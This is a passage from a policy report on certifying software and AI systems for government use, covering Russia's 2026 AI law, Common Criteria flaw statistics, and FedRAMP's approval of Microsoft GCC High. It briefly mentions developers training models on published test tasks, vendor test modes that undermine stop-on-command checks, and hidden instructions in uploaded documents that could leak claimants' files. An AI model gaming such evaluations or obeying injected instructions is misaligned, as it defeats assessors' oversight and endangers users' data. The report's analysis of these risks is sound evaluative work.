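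- location, meaning that all data processing takes place in Russia;
- quality, as defined by the ministry, state corporation or central bank responsible for the sector.

The security condition came close to robustness in the sense used here, but it would have been hard to apply. In ordinary software, an undeclared capability is typically a hidden function, such as a secret password, and an inspector can look for it in the source code, but a model's weights cannot be read in this way. The draft left the agencies to work out what a convincing check would be.

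"Trusted" was a separate category from "sovereign" and "national", which concerned origin. Under the March draft, sovereign and national models had to be developed and trained in Russia by Russian citizens and companies, essentially on Russian data. Companies objected that no Russian model met all the criteria for sovereignty, since every one used foreign components and open datasets. Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* also reported their complaints that the law would raise the cost of adopting AI, slow product launches, push development abroad and cut Russians off from advanced technology. *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (Soluyanov, 2026) described a further concern that there was too little Russian-language data to train a good model. A presidential council on civil law thought that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright.

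KKMP's *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026) lists the law's official aims as faster development of AI, the security of people, society and the state, and technological sovereignty. These aims conflict, because a security check slows development and a strict rule on origin may leave the state with a worse model.

The government gave way in stages, as the table shows.

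| | March draft | May revision | Law passed in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trusted" models with security certification | Yes, for state systems | Yes, and foreign systems could qualify | No such category |
| Training data for "sovereign" and "national" models | Essentially Russian | Any available data | Any available data |
| Foreign open-source parts in a "national" model | Very limited | Allowed | Allowed |

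In June the government cut the bill from 21 articles to 13 and removed the trusted category. The lower house passed it on 8 July and the upper house approved it on 17 July. *Путин подписал закон, закладывающий правовую основу для развития ИИ в России* (Кузнецов, 2026) reported on 26 July that President Putin had signed it. The law firm Denuo's summary, *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), presents the deletions as a response to criticism. But according to Meduza, experts had objected most to the sovereign and national categories, and those remained in a looser form. The complaints about cost and delay apply to any certification. They are reasons to make certification cheaper and quicker, but they do not show that a state system can do without it.

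In May, a foreign model that passed the security check could have qualified for use in a Russian ministry. The final law bars foreign companies' models from sovereign or national status, however secure they are, and lets Russian models qualify without the certification that the March draft required. The government may also restrict state systems to sovereign and national models. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) reports that existing systems are exempt until September 2032 if they keep their data in Russia.

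### The register returns with a different test

The ministry's draft rules for the new law, published in late November, bring back a register of AI models and would take effect on 1 March 2027. According to Sostav.ru's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026), the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences would first test the model. The ministry would then check the developer's documents and ask the security agencies for their agreement, and a government commission would make the decision. The ministry plans to make the register public.

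Some of this is better than what assessors elsewhere can expect. The institute could send the model as many questions as it liked, on any subject, and the federal budget would pay for the examination, so the institute would not depend on fees from the companies it tests. In Коммерсантъ's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей* (2026), the business daily reported the ministry's estimate that developers would spend 498 million roubles in all over six years, on paperwork, corrections, access and appeals. The ministry counted 1,490 potentially affected companies, which gives

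498,000,000 ÷ 1,490 ≈ 334,000 roubles each,

or about $4,000 at the exchange rate of the day. The average is probably misleading, because the 1,490 are owners of listed software with AI features, and very few of them can have a large model of their own. If only 20 applied and the total were right, each would spend about 25 million roubles, or $300,000. Neither figure appears to include the hardware. For sovereign status, each computing cluster that the developer uses must manage at least four exaflops, or four billion billion operations a second. That is a measure of size, and a model does not become more truthful or easier to stop because its owner has a bigger computer.

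The main weakness is that the institute would test whether the model's answers comply with Russian law and "traditional values". It would give the model set tasks and grade its answers using reference answers and other AI models. Дождь's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026), from the independent television channel TV Rain, reported that the institute would update and publish the tasks no more than once a year. Developers could train on the published tasks, and a model that had learned those answers might do much worse on new questions.

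Such a test can also penalise honesty. In 2022 a Moscow court sentenced the politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years in prison for what he said about the killing of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine. A model that answered a question about Bucha accurately could presumably fail the legal part of the examination, while one that repeated the official account could pass. Putin's stated concern is that a model trained on "alien values" quietly passes them on to its users. That concern is reasonable, but a government that chooses the approved values can use a model to influence people in the same way.

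### What domestic ownership protects against

Domestic ownership and hosting reduce two risks, one of which is foreign access to data. If the benefits agency's assistant runs in a Russian data centre with a Russian owner, a foreign court will find it much harder to order the owner to hand over claimants' records. This protection comes mainly from where the data are and who controls the computers, so the agency would keep much of it if it ran a foreign open-weight model on the same machines. The protection does not extend to access by the Russian authorities.

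An origin rule can also protect against loss of supply. An agency that has the weights on its own machines cannot lose its assistant overnight, the way users of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models did under the US export controls. For sovereign models, the law goes further and requires that the developer be able to reproduce the whole development process, including training. This is probably the strongest argument for an origin rule, but Russia still depends on foreign companies for the most advanced AI chips.

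Ownership also gives a government some leverage, because a ministry can demand documents from a domestic developer and fine it if it refuses. Under the new law, developers of sovereign and national models must write rules for updating the model and taking it out of service, and keep technical documentation good enough to assess its security. Domestic origin can therefore make a security assessment easier, but it doesn't replace one.

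The failures that matter most to the benefits agency have little to do with a model's nationality. A Russian model can leak a claimant's file, make up a benefit rate or fail to stop when ordered to, just as an American one can. "National" status is an especially weak guide to these risks because a company may build such a model on an open one from abroad, such as China's Qwen or DeepSeek. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) points out that a firm can count as a developer by further developing someone else's model. The firm's version inherits much of the original's behaviour, including flaws the firm may not know about.

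The evidence consists of rules, counts and press reports. The figure of 28,000 programs shows how many products met the conditions for listing, but not whether they leak data or break down less often than others. Data on such outcomes are scarce. A useful study would compare similar listed and unlisted programs by how many serious flaws were found in each and how long their developers took to fix them.

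An origin rule may even add risk by leaving buyers few choices. In June an IT market source told the Russian news outlet RBC that Sberbank's model met the criteria for sovereign status and Yandex's for national status. If the government makes the two categories compulsory and few other models qualify, a flaw in one approved model could affect a large share of ministries at once.

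## Common Criteria: thousands of certificates and an evaluator's account

Russia's software register contains little information about how listed products turn out. Researchers can learn far more from Common Criteria, the international standard behind certificates such as V-FRONT's, because governments have issued certificates under it for over 25 years and publish much of the paperwork. On 24 August 2026, the sec-certs database held 6,788 certificates for smartcards, firewalls, operating systems, printers and other products with security functions. Such products are easier to specify than an AI model, and the laboratories have had decades of practice, so problems that persist in these certificates will probably be at least as bad in certificates for AI.

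### How an evaluation works

Suppose a company wants to sell a firewall to a defence ministry. It first writes a security target, a document that describes the product and lists the only security claims the laboratory will check. These might be that the firewall rejects outdated encryption, locks out anyone who keeps typing the wrong password, and records every change an administrator makes.

The company can choose its own claims or take them from a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product. Two firewalls that meet the same profile share at least a core of requirements, which makes them easier to compare. *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice* (Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier, 2014) found that only 14% of certified products met a profile, though it concentrated on fairly strict evaluations. In 2024, 323 of 382 newly certified products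 (85%) met one, according to *CC Statistics 2024*, a count by Applus+ Laboratories, a company that carries out evaluations.

An evaluation may also have an assurance level, from 1 to 7, which shows how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. Kaluvuri and colleagues point out that the level does not show whether the software is secure. A laboratory could examine a firewall's login screen at level 5 and never look at its remote-access function. The United States has dropped the levels and requires a product to match its profile exactly. France, Germany and the Netherlands issue most of the high-level certificates.

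The laboratory has to set up the product by following the vendor's manuals. After the evaluation, the national authority publishes the security target and a short certification report, but the laboratory's detailed report stays confidential. A buyer can therefore read the vendor's claims, but not how the laboratory tested them or what it sent back for correction.

According to Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products*, participating countries recognise each other's certificates only at levels 1 and 2, or up to level 4 if the product meets an internationally agreed profile. A level 6 certificate without such a profile counts as a lower-level one abroad. In 2025 the EU rolled out its own scheme based on Common Criteria, according to ICCC's *2026 CC Statistics Report* (2026), a conference talk announcement.

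An evaluation takes months or even years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Kaluvuri and colleagues put a level 4 evaluation at one to two years, and noted that the vendor has often released a new version by the time it ends. The certificate is then valid for several years. In sec-certs' *Common Criteria* listings, a US certificate for Juniper's network software runs from June 2026 to June 2028, while French certificates for passport software issued at about the same time run for five years.

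### Matching certificates to known flaws

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) built the database at Masaryk University in Czechia and, in *sec-certs*, used it to find out how many certified products have publicly known flaws. Their program downloaded the documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates, then looked for each product in the US National Vulnerability Database, which records reported flaws and the product versions they affect. A match required identical vendors, version numbers that agreed and very similar product names. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and judged 89% of them correct.

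The program found at least one known flaw for 88 of the active certificates (5.4%) and 274 of the archived ones (7.4%). Together that makes

362 ÷ 5,356 ≈ 6.8%.

This sounds reassuring, but the program could find a matching product record for only 684 certificates. For the other 87% it had no way of detecting a flaw. Among the certificates with a match, the share is

362 ÷ 684 ≈ 53%.

The second figure is probably too high, because a product is more likely to have a record if somebody has reported a flaw in it. The true share could lie almost anywhere between the two.

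Smartcards are the largest gap in the vulnerability data. They account for about a third of all Common Criteria certificates, but Janovsky and colleagues found only 23 smartcard certificates with a known flaw, involving just two separate flaws. The researchers attribute this to the industry's habit of not reporting flaws to the public database, and they left smartcards out of the rest of their statistics.

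They describe their results as a lower bound, since many flaws never reach the database. That is broadly right, although some of the matches are wrong. If 11% of the 362 were mistaken, the count would fall by about 40. The program also counted flaws in any part of a product, including parts the laboratory did not have to examine. So the figures are a better guide to what buyers of certified products get than to how often laboratories make mistakes.

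Of the vulnerabilities that the program found, 59% became public after the product's certification. An evaluator could not have looked these up, though a skilled one might have discovered some of them. The other 41% were already public when the authority issued the certificate. The vendor may have fixed the flaw without changing the version number, the flaw may lie in a part outside the evaluation, or the laboratory may have missed it. Janovsky and colleagues complain that the public documents often give too little information to tell these cases apart.

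Certified products also have the same kinds of flaw as other software. The most common was the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold, with 892 of 3,114 vulnerabilities. The eight most common types in a study of open-source projects were all among the top 15 for certified products. This suggests that certification does not eliminate any particular type of mistake, but it does not show whether certified products have fewer mistakes overall.

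To tell whether certification reduces flaws, the researchers would have needed a comparison group of uncertified products, and they had none. If 7% of certified firewalls and 14% of similar uncertified ones have a known flaw, certification may be doing a lot of good, but if the figure is 7% for both, it may be doing nothing. Even then, the numbers would be hard to interpret, because more people look for flaws in popular products.

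### Stricter evaluations and milder flaws

Janovsky and colleagues could compare certified products with each other, and they tested whether products that had gone through stricter evaluations had fewer or less severe flaws while their certificates were valid. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 (stricter evaluation always goes with fewer or less severe flaws) through 0 (no relationship) to +1 (the reverse of −1).

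| What the evaluation demanded more of | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Configuration management (keeping track of what each version contains) | −0.08 | −0.35 |

Products with higher assurance levels tended to have less severe flaws, but hardly fewer of them. The correlation between level and severity, −0.28, is real but modest. Its square is about 0.08, so differences in level account for roughly 8% of the variation in the severity ranking. The correlation also comes from a smaller group of products, because only a product with at least one known flaw has an average severity.

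This is the best statistical evidence in favour of Common Criteria. A plausible explanation is that careful testing catches the worst mistakes and leaves many minor ones. But a company that can afford a strict evaluation and produce the evidence for it may simply write better software. A ministry choosing between two firewalls can treat the higher level as a mildly good sign either way. But a government that wants to improve software by demanding stricter evaluations needs to know which explanation is right, because if good companies just happen to choose high levels, forcing everyone else to do so will mainly cost money.

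Another point in the scheme's favour is that its certificates claim very little. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, a former evaluator's account of how evaluations go wrong, stresses that a certificate only reports the result of checking one version against its security target, and does not promise that the product has no flaws. Nothing in the statistics shows that this narrow claim was false for any of the 362 certificates, and it was probably true for most of them, but problems arise when a buyer takes "certified" to mean "secure".

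### ROCA and the Estonian identity cards

In 2017 researchers published ROCA, an attack on security chips made by the German company Infineon. Many such chips use RSA, a method in which the chip keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. RSA is safe only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. Infineon's key-generation library, RSALib, produced keys with a pattern that let an attacker do that. Laboratories had examined the affected chips at high assurance levels.

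Estonia had issued identity cards with these chips, and its citizens could use the cards to vote online. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the government learned of the flaw only at the beginning of September 2017, shortly before municipal elections. But a warning from an affected health-service provider in Austria had gone out to all EU members on 20 June. It named two card products and a company other than Infineon, and mentioned a weakness in a cryptographic library. Nobody in the Estonian government could tell from this that Estonian cards were affected.

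The certificates should have helped, because a card's documents usually mention the certificate of the chip inside it. Janovsky and colleagues retraced the search that an analyst could have made with only the Austrian warning to go on:

1. The two products named in the warning have certificates, which refer to the certificates of two Infineon chips.
2. Both chips contain version 1.02.013 of the RSA library, which fits the weakness described in the warning.
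3. More than 100 other certificates refer to those two chips, but the Estonian card's certificate is not one of them, because the card uses a different Infineon chip with the same library.

To find the Estonian card, the analyst would have had to realise that the products shared a library and then start again from every chip that contained it. An automatic search along the references would have missed the card. The public vulnerability record did not help much either, because at first it listed only the chips that protect laptops, although most of Infineon's smartcards had the same flaw.

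Better records would have made the search much easier. On the official website, a search for "RSALib" finds three certificates, and a search for "1.02.013" finds 32. The sec-certs program linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that refer to them. The researchers concede that affected products are easier to find when you already know the answer, and a reference does not prove that a product uses the faulty code. Still, an authority could have required vendors to list their products' components in a form computers can search, at very little cost compared with the evaluation.

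A flaw in a shared component can affect many certified products. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) mapped the references between 5,394 certified products and found that 77 of them depended on one chip with the ROCA flaw. In November 2023, the ten most widely used components supported 23% of all smartcards with valid certificates. AI assistants could have the same problem. An authority that certifies 50 of them may think it has 50 separate assurances when most depend on the same two or three models.

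The same thing happened to Infineon again. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, described a different flaw in the company's cryptographic library, which had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. If each evaluation had had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it would have been

0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 1.7%.

Either each evaluation had much less than a 5% chance, or the 80 evaluations were far from independent, and both are likely. Laboratories are allowed to reuse earlier results for unchanged parts of a product, which saves a lot of money, but a later evaluation may then never re-examine an old mistake.

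EUCLEAK is hard to exploit in practice because the attacker needs the physical device, expensive equipment and considerable skill. Roche advised people to keep using the affected security keys because they still protect well against fake login pages. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported that some products certified in Germany had to go through certification again and met the criteria only with updated software.

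### Nine ways for an evaluation to go wrong

The statistics cover what happens before and after an evaluation, but not the evaluation itself. Patel describes the evaluation from experience at an accredited US laboratory, where the work was mostly testing encryption and checking manuals for network and server products. Patel lists nine types of failure and the usual cause of each.

| Type of failure | Example |
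|---|---|
| Scope | The vendor leaves out functions that customers rely on |
| Choice of profile | The profile requires the device to store its own audit records, and it has no storage for them |
| Claims | The security target lists twelve encryption options, and the device offers nine |
| Evidence | The laboratory cannot show that a device refused a connection for the right reason |
| Cryptography | The vendor cannot explain where a bought-in chip gets its random numbers |
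| Test coverage | The laboratory tests a device thoroughly when it receives connections, but hardly when it makes them |
| Vulnerability analysis | The evaluator never looks up an outdated component because nobody disclosed it |
| Instructions | Restarting the device undoes the certified settings |
| Drift | A security patch turns the product into an uncertified version |

Patel traces seven of the nine to decisions that a vendor could have made differently, often years before the evaluation. The other two, vulnerability analysis and drift, come from the way the scheme works, and no vendor can fully prevent them.

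This is one person's experience at one laboratory, under one country's scheme, from 2019 to 2021. Patel does not estimate how often any of the failures occurs. Confidentiality rules prevent the paper from naming products from Patel's own work, so its named examples come from public documents. Its account of test coverage relies mostly on laboratory work, while its accounts of scope, vulnerability analysis and drift rely mostly on public sources that others can check.

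Some of the nine show the scheme working. When a security target lists twelve encryption options and the device offers only nine, the laboratory tests each option and finds an error that a buyer relying on the brochure would miss. The vendor then has to correct the claim or the product before the product can be certified.

#### Where the vendor draws the line

Limiting the scope of an evaluation is probably the easiest way to make a certificate worthless without making it false. A vendor can leave a function out, or assume that something outside the product handles a security problem. For example, the vendor may state in the security target that the customer's own login system checks passwords. Patel notes that each such assumption may be reasonable, but that enough of them can leave the laboratory with little to test.

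Janovsky and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the evaluation of a certified network camera assumed that its local network was trustworthy. The certification report stated that attackers had "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to that network, so the laboratory probably never tested the network connection, although many attacks on a camera would come through it. An AI vendor could similarly assume that the documents its users upload contain no hidden instructions. The certificate for the benefits agency's assistant would then be accurate but would not cover one of the most likely ways to steal a claimant's file.

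Vendors cannot choose the scope of an evaluation entirely as they like. Patel quotes the revision history of a published security target in which the vendor widened the scope after the certifiers objected. Strict profiles also prevent a vendor from dropping an inconvenient requirement. But Janovsky and colleagues found in their study of references that some vendors had responded to a newly discovered flaw by narrowing the scope of the certificate instead of fixing it. Sometimes this is the only option, because certain chips cannot be updated once they are in a card, but the customer's card still has the flaw.

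#### Where testing gets thin

Within the agreed scope, laboratories test some requirements much more thoroughly than others, mainly because some are easier to test. When a firewall receives a connection, the evaluator controls the other computer and can send it anything, but when the firewall has to start the connection, the evaluator depends on whatever commands the product offers. Patel sometimes had to copy testing software onto the device to run the test at all. Both requirements get the same "pass", and the certificate does not record how thoroughly each was tested.

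Promises about how a product behaves when part of it fails are even harder to test. A security target may state that a device refuses to start if its random number generator breaks. To test this, someone has to break the generator, which is often impossible from outside. The vendor then supplies a version of the software that can simulate the fault, so the laboratory tests something slightly different from what customers buy. A test of whether an AI system stops on command can have the same problem if the vendor adds a test mode for the assessor.

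Laboratories also tend to test one setting at a time. For a product with 20 settings that can each be on or off, this takes about 20 tests, while the number of possible combinations is

2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

No laboratory could test every combination of a product's functions, and most combinations are harmless. But some flaws appear only when two functions interact, and the standard tests do not systematically cover these. AI systems can have the same problem. A model may behave well with only a search tool or only database access, but leak records when it has both.

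#### What the vulnerability analysis covers

In evaluations under the US type of profile, "vulnerability analysis" means that the evaluator searches public sources for known flaws and then tests whether the product has them. Buyers may imagine that it means experts spending weeks trying to break in. The evaluation assumes an attacker with little time, ordinary equipment and only public knowledge, which does not describe an intelligence service trying to get into a defence ministry.

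Patel still considers the search useful because it catches old flaws in borrowed components, if the vendor discloses them. It can find few flaws that nobody has thought of. Researchers once defeated a certified card payment terminal by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire inside. High-level evaluations assume a much stronger attacker, but they also missed the ROCA and EUCLEAK vulnerabilities. How hard an evaluator looks also depends on their skill and remaining time, and the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory.

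An authority has no good way to prescribe this kind of work, because it can order a laboratory to try twelve encryption options but not to find an unknown flaw. At most, it can set a minimum effort and publish what the evaluator tried. Buyers would then know whether the laboratory had spent two days or two months on the attack.

### Patching or staying certified

When the vendor of a certified product releases a security patch, the customer must either install it and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version and its known flaw. Patel describes fleets of devices in both states. The customer should usually install the patch, since a published flaw is a concrete danger and a certificate is only evidence about the past. But a purchasing rule that requires the certified version can push an agency towards the more dangerous choice.

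The scheme has a procedure meant to avoid this dilemma. *Assurance Continuity* (2021), published by the standard's development board (CCDB), requires the vendor to describe the change, test it and write an analysis of its effect on security. The national authority then decides whether the change is minor or major. If it is minor, the authority adds the new version to the existing listing, generally without involving a laboratory. Vendors can generally use this route for up to two years after certification. If the change is major, the laboratory has to evaluate the product again, although it can reuse earlier results.

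Telling minor changes from major ones is difficult. CCDB states that there is no fixed method, that a change to a tiny part of a product can have far-reaching effects, and that several minor changes can add up to a major one. A bug fix may be either. The authority has to start from the vendor's own analysis, which it does not publish in full. Under the rules, maintenance gives no assurance against attacks discovered since the original certificate, so a listing can show last month's version number with a two-year-old analysis of attacks.

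Janovsky and colleagues found 25 maintenance updates for products in which a flaw had become public between certification and the update. In one case, the vendor fixed three flaws three years after certification, although all three had been public before the product was certified. Another update left a vulnerable function in the product and changed the manual to make sure it stayed switched off. In several updates, the flaws were said to be outside the scope of the evaluation, with the reasons given only in the confidential analysis. These are the worst examples from a small group, and the argument about scope may have been correct each time, but customers cannot check it.

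Certificates can also end early without explanation. The researchers found 43 that were valid for less than a year, and only two of the certified products had a known flaw. They suspect that most ended for reasons unrelated to security, but the rules make this hard to verify. If a vendor asks a laboratory to test an old product against new attacks and the product fails, the vendor can keep the report private. The authority then moves the certificate to the archive, where it looks like any other expired one.

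Older figures suggest that maintained products are less likely to have known flaws. In 2014, Kaluvuri and colleagues found known flaws in 25% of the databases under maintenance and 85% of those that were not. However, the comparison covered only a handful of databases, and careful vendors are probably more likely both to fix flaws and to keep up their certificates. Only 22% of all certified products were under maintenance at the time. For most of the others, the certificate presumably still applied only to the original version after the vendor had moved on to newer ones.

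A product may leave its certified configuration even without a patch. An administrator may turn on an old encryption option for one customer and forget about it, or may never have seen the separate manual that explains the certified settings. Patel's most practical suggestion is a command that reports whether a device is in its certified configuration. Some vendors already supply a tool for this. A ministry with 500 firewalls could use it to find out which ones the certificate still covers, although it would not make an old certificate more current.

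### Daily releases and learned behaviour

Patel ends with products that do not fit the scheme at all. If a vendor releases a new version every week and an evaluation takes nine months, the certified version is about 39 releases old when the certificate appears. Customers of a cloud service cannot choose to stay on that version. They no longer face the dilemma about patching, since they get every fix immediately, but they also get every other change.

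One solution would be to certify the vendor's process for making and testing new versions, and to examine a few versions as a check. Another would be to certify a small core that rarely changes and accept that the rest will keep changing. Patel thinks both would weaken what a certificate now means and that neither is ready for use. Certifying the process seems to suit a hosted AI model better, because the model's core is its weights, which may also change. But the certificate's value would depend on how many versions the assessor sampled and whether the vendor knew in advance which ones.

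AI models pose a more basic difficulty because Common Criteria works best with lists. A firewall's security target can name twelve encryption options, and the laboratory can try each of them, but nobody can list everything that a trained model does. The model's version changes whenever its weights do, and people usually discover its typical failures by using or attacking it, not by reading its specification. Patel considers it unclear what a requirement for such a component should state or what a standard test of it would look like.

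Patel had not evaluated AI systems, and this part of the argument may be too pessimistic. An authority could set a statistical requirement, such as that the benefits assistant disclose another person's record in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts of a stated kind. If the assessor made about 30,000 randomly chosen attempts of that kind and saw no disclosure, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the assistant met the requirement. Software could run the attempts in a day or two. The certificate would have to describe the attempts as precisely as it now describes the version, because the figure would not apply to an attacker who tried something else.

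## FedRAMP: audits and the Microsoft GCC High case

Common Criteria works best for products that customers install and leave unchanged. Most AI assistants run on the vendor's computers, and the US government has a separate scheme for such cloud services, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). GSA runs the program, which began in 2011. Its public list, the FedRAMP Marketplace, now includes ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. FedRAMP is easier to study than most schemes because congressional auditors have examined it and journalists have reconstructed one of its decisions from internal records.

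### How a cloud service gets onto the list

Most listed services went through the procedure described in GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024):

1. The provider determines the service's impact level (low, moderate or high), meaning how much harm a breach could do. The level sets the baseline, a standard collection of security controls such as encryption and limits on access.
2. The provider writes a security plan that explains how the service meets each control.
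3. An accredited assessor, which the provider hires, tests the controls and reports any weaknesses. The provider draws up a plan for fixing them.
4. An agency that wants the service acts as its sponsor. It reviews the documents and, if it accepts the risk, authorises its own use.
5. FedRAMP's central office reviews the assessment, asks for corrections and lists the service as authorised.

Other agencies can then reuse the documents for their own authorisations, but a listing covers only the provider's share of the security work. If the benefits agency ran its assistant on a listed service, the provider might be responsible for encrypting claimants' records and the agency for closing the accounts of staff who leave.

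According to GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), listed providers had to upload monitoring reports every month and have the most important controls retested at least once a year. They also had to request approval for significant changes to their services.

### Two GAO audits

For the 2019 audit, GAO surveyed 24 large agencies and 83 providers, 47 of which replied, and examined the authorisation documents for ten systems at four agencies. For the 2024 audit, it sent a questionnaire to six agencies and 13 providers and analysed government-wide data. It warned that the replies might not be typical of agencies and providers in general.

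Use of the scheme grew quickly. The 24 agencies had 390 authorisations in June 2017, 926 in July 2019 and 1,478 in April 2023. By then the list contained 300 services, which gives

1,478 ÷ 300 ≈ 4.9 authorisations per service.

Agencies were therefore sharing assessments, as intended.

Many agencies also used services that were not on the list, although the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the White House, required them to use FedRAMP. GAO found in 2019 that 15 of the 24 agencies used unlisted services. One agency used 90 of them and the other 14 used 157 in total. In late 2022, nine agencies still used some. Officials at two agencies could not find a listed service that met their needs. Officials at another said FedRAMP took so long that their agency had issued its own authorisation in the meantime. GAO partly blamed OMB, which had not checked whether agencies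 complied.

Five of the six agencies in the later audit could estimate the cost of sponsoring a service. Most of their estimates fell between $69,000 and $400,000, with a few as low as $12,000 and one of $706,000. Eight providers reported costs of $300,000 to $3.7 million, averaging $1.55 million. Some of this spread comes from differences in what providers counted. One provider's $367,000 covered only its assessor, while another's $3 million included staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure.

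Only two providers told GAO that assessors interpreted the same requirements differently, and 22 of 23 agencies found the assessors' work helpful in 2019. But the agencies' approval is weak evidence that the assessments are accurate, because agencies like assessors partly for saving them from reviewing a service themselves.

The authorisation documents had gaps. The agency had fully summarised its tests of the controls it was responsible for in only three of the ten cases. GSA, which runs FedRAMP, left out the results for 17 controls on one of its own systems. Somebody may still have done those tests, but the official signing the authorisation could not tell from the summary.

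Monitoring was also weak. Providers sent reports as copy-protected PDFs, Word files and spreadsheets, which agencies could not easily load into their security software. In the 2019 survey, 21 of 23 agencies thought monitoring needed improvement. Agencies sometimes missed new reports because they did not know the website could alert them.

However, 11 agencies said FedRAMP had made their data more secure, 10 saw no change and one said its data was less secure. These are the opinions of the agencies that chose the services. Neither audit compared breaches at listed and unlisted services.

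### The review of GCC High

GCC High is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. In March 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported on how FedRAMP came to authorise it. The reporters used internal memos, logs, emails and minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department sponsored GCC High. After an assessor examined the service and the department did its own review, Melinda Rogers, then deputy chief information officer, approved it in early 2020. The department soon began using it, and the Marketplace listed it as "in process", which was good advertising for Microsoft.

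FedRAMP's office received the application in April 2020 and soon noticed that important material was missing. It wanted diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where the system encrypted it. An email may pass through many servers, and an intruder could read it on any unencrypted stretch. Microsoft said that diagrams for every service would be too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with its email system, Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where encryption began and ended. The reviewers supplied a template, but the diagrams that came back did not satisfy them either. The reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail.

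According to a former reviewer, the two firms that assessed GCC High, Coalfire and its successor Kratos, privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that they could not get enough information from Microsoft to assess it properly. Microsoft was paying both firms. Kratos nevertheless recommended the product in its official assessment. Kratos told ProPublica that it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, and that Microsoft had submitted all the required diagrams.

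In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review and told Microsoft that it would have to start again. By then the staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions. Over 42 months, that comes to

480 ÷ 42 ≈ 11 hours a month.

Most of the three and a half years therefore went on waiting for answers.

Microsoft objected. At a meeting that December, Rogers, by then the Justice Department's chief information officer, took the company's side and criticised FedRAMP's work, according to two attendees. In the summer of 2024 a new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review with a different team, which set the diagrams aside and looked at other evidence. The team finished reviewing only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams. It found fundamental problems, including in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. In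 its summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, four years and eight months after receiving the application. It set conditions for continued oversight. In a cover report, it also described the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks and urged agencies to review the documents carefully. The warning was in the document package, so a buyer who checked only the public list could miss it.

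### Dependence and the cost of refusal

The team's summary gave a practical reason for approval: "Not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H." Agencies could use the product throughout the review, and the Justice Department's approval had encouraged others to adopt it. Defence contractors had also bought it, and some worried that they were breaking Pentagon rules requiring their cloud services to meet FedRAMP's standards.

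This is vendor capture through dependence, and it can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose that moving to another service costs an agency $5 million. If FedRAMP refuses a product before anyone has adopted it, nobody has to move. Once 20 agencies use it, the same refusal costs them $100 million, although the product is no safer. A breach would also do more damage with 20 agencies on the service, so a large number of users is not by itself a good reason to approve it. But the cost of moving is certain and immediate, so officials who would have to manage the disruption are likely to give it more weight than a breach that may never happen.

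Dependence can also turn a customer into an advocate for the vendor. If hackers had broken into GCC High while it lacked FedRAMP's approval, Rogers would have had to answer for the decision to use it. Microsoft hired her in 2025. The company says her hiring was unconnected to the decisions about GCC High and that she stands by her evaluation.

There is a reasonable case for FedRAMP's conditional approval of GCC High. Agencies could not have left the service immediately, and the Justice Department thought even an imperfect cloud service was better than its old data centres. The conditions at least gave FedRAMP some continuing leverage over Microsoft. This argument would be stronger if FedRAMP had enough staff to enforce them, but by March 2026 it had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade.

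Microsoft told ProPublica it had provided comprehensive documentation, fixed problems where possible and met the conditions of the authorisation. It said it had never received the second team's criticisms. John Bergin, its main contact with FedRAMP, admitted the diagrams had fallen short but blamed the lack of a standard for drawing them. He also argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of assessors it had approved. That is a fair criticism of the scheme's design, although FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective plan because it thought the firm should press Microsoft harder.

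GSA did not answer questions about GCC High. It said that FedRAMP now had stronger oversight, and that the program's role was "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. The White House had asked for more in a 2024 memo, including rigorous reviews of providers' encryption. GCC High is a problem even by GSA's narrower standard, because the reviewers mainly complained that they lacked enough information.

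The case shows that FedRAMP can list a product whose security its own reviewers could not establish. GCC High may still have been secure. Missing diagrams do not mean that data travelled unencrypted, and ProPublica reported no break-in through the weaknesses that worried the reviewers. The Chinese hackers who stole senior officials' emails in 2023 broke into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft product that FedRAMP had also authorised.

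One case can't show how often FedRAMP authorises products despite unresolved objections, because reporters look for unusual cases and this one was unusual. To estimate the rate, someone would have to check a random sample of authorisations for unresolved objections. There is some reason to expect other cases, because GAO found around 2020 that FedRAMP had authorised many applications with missing details.

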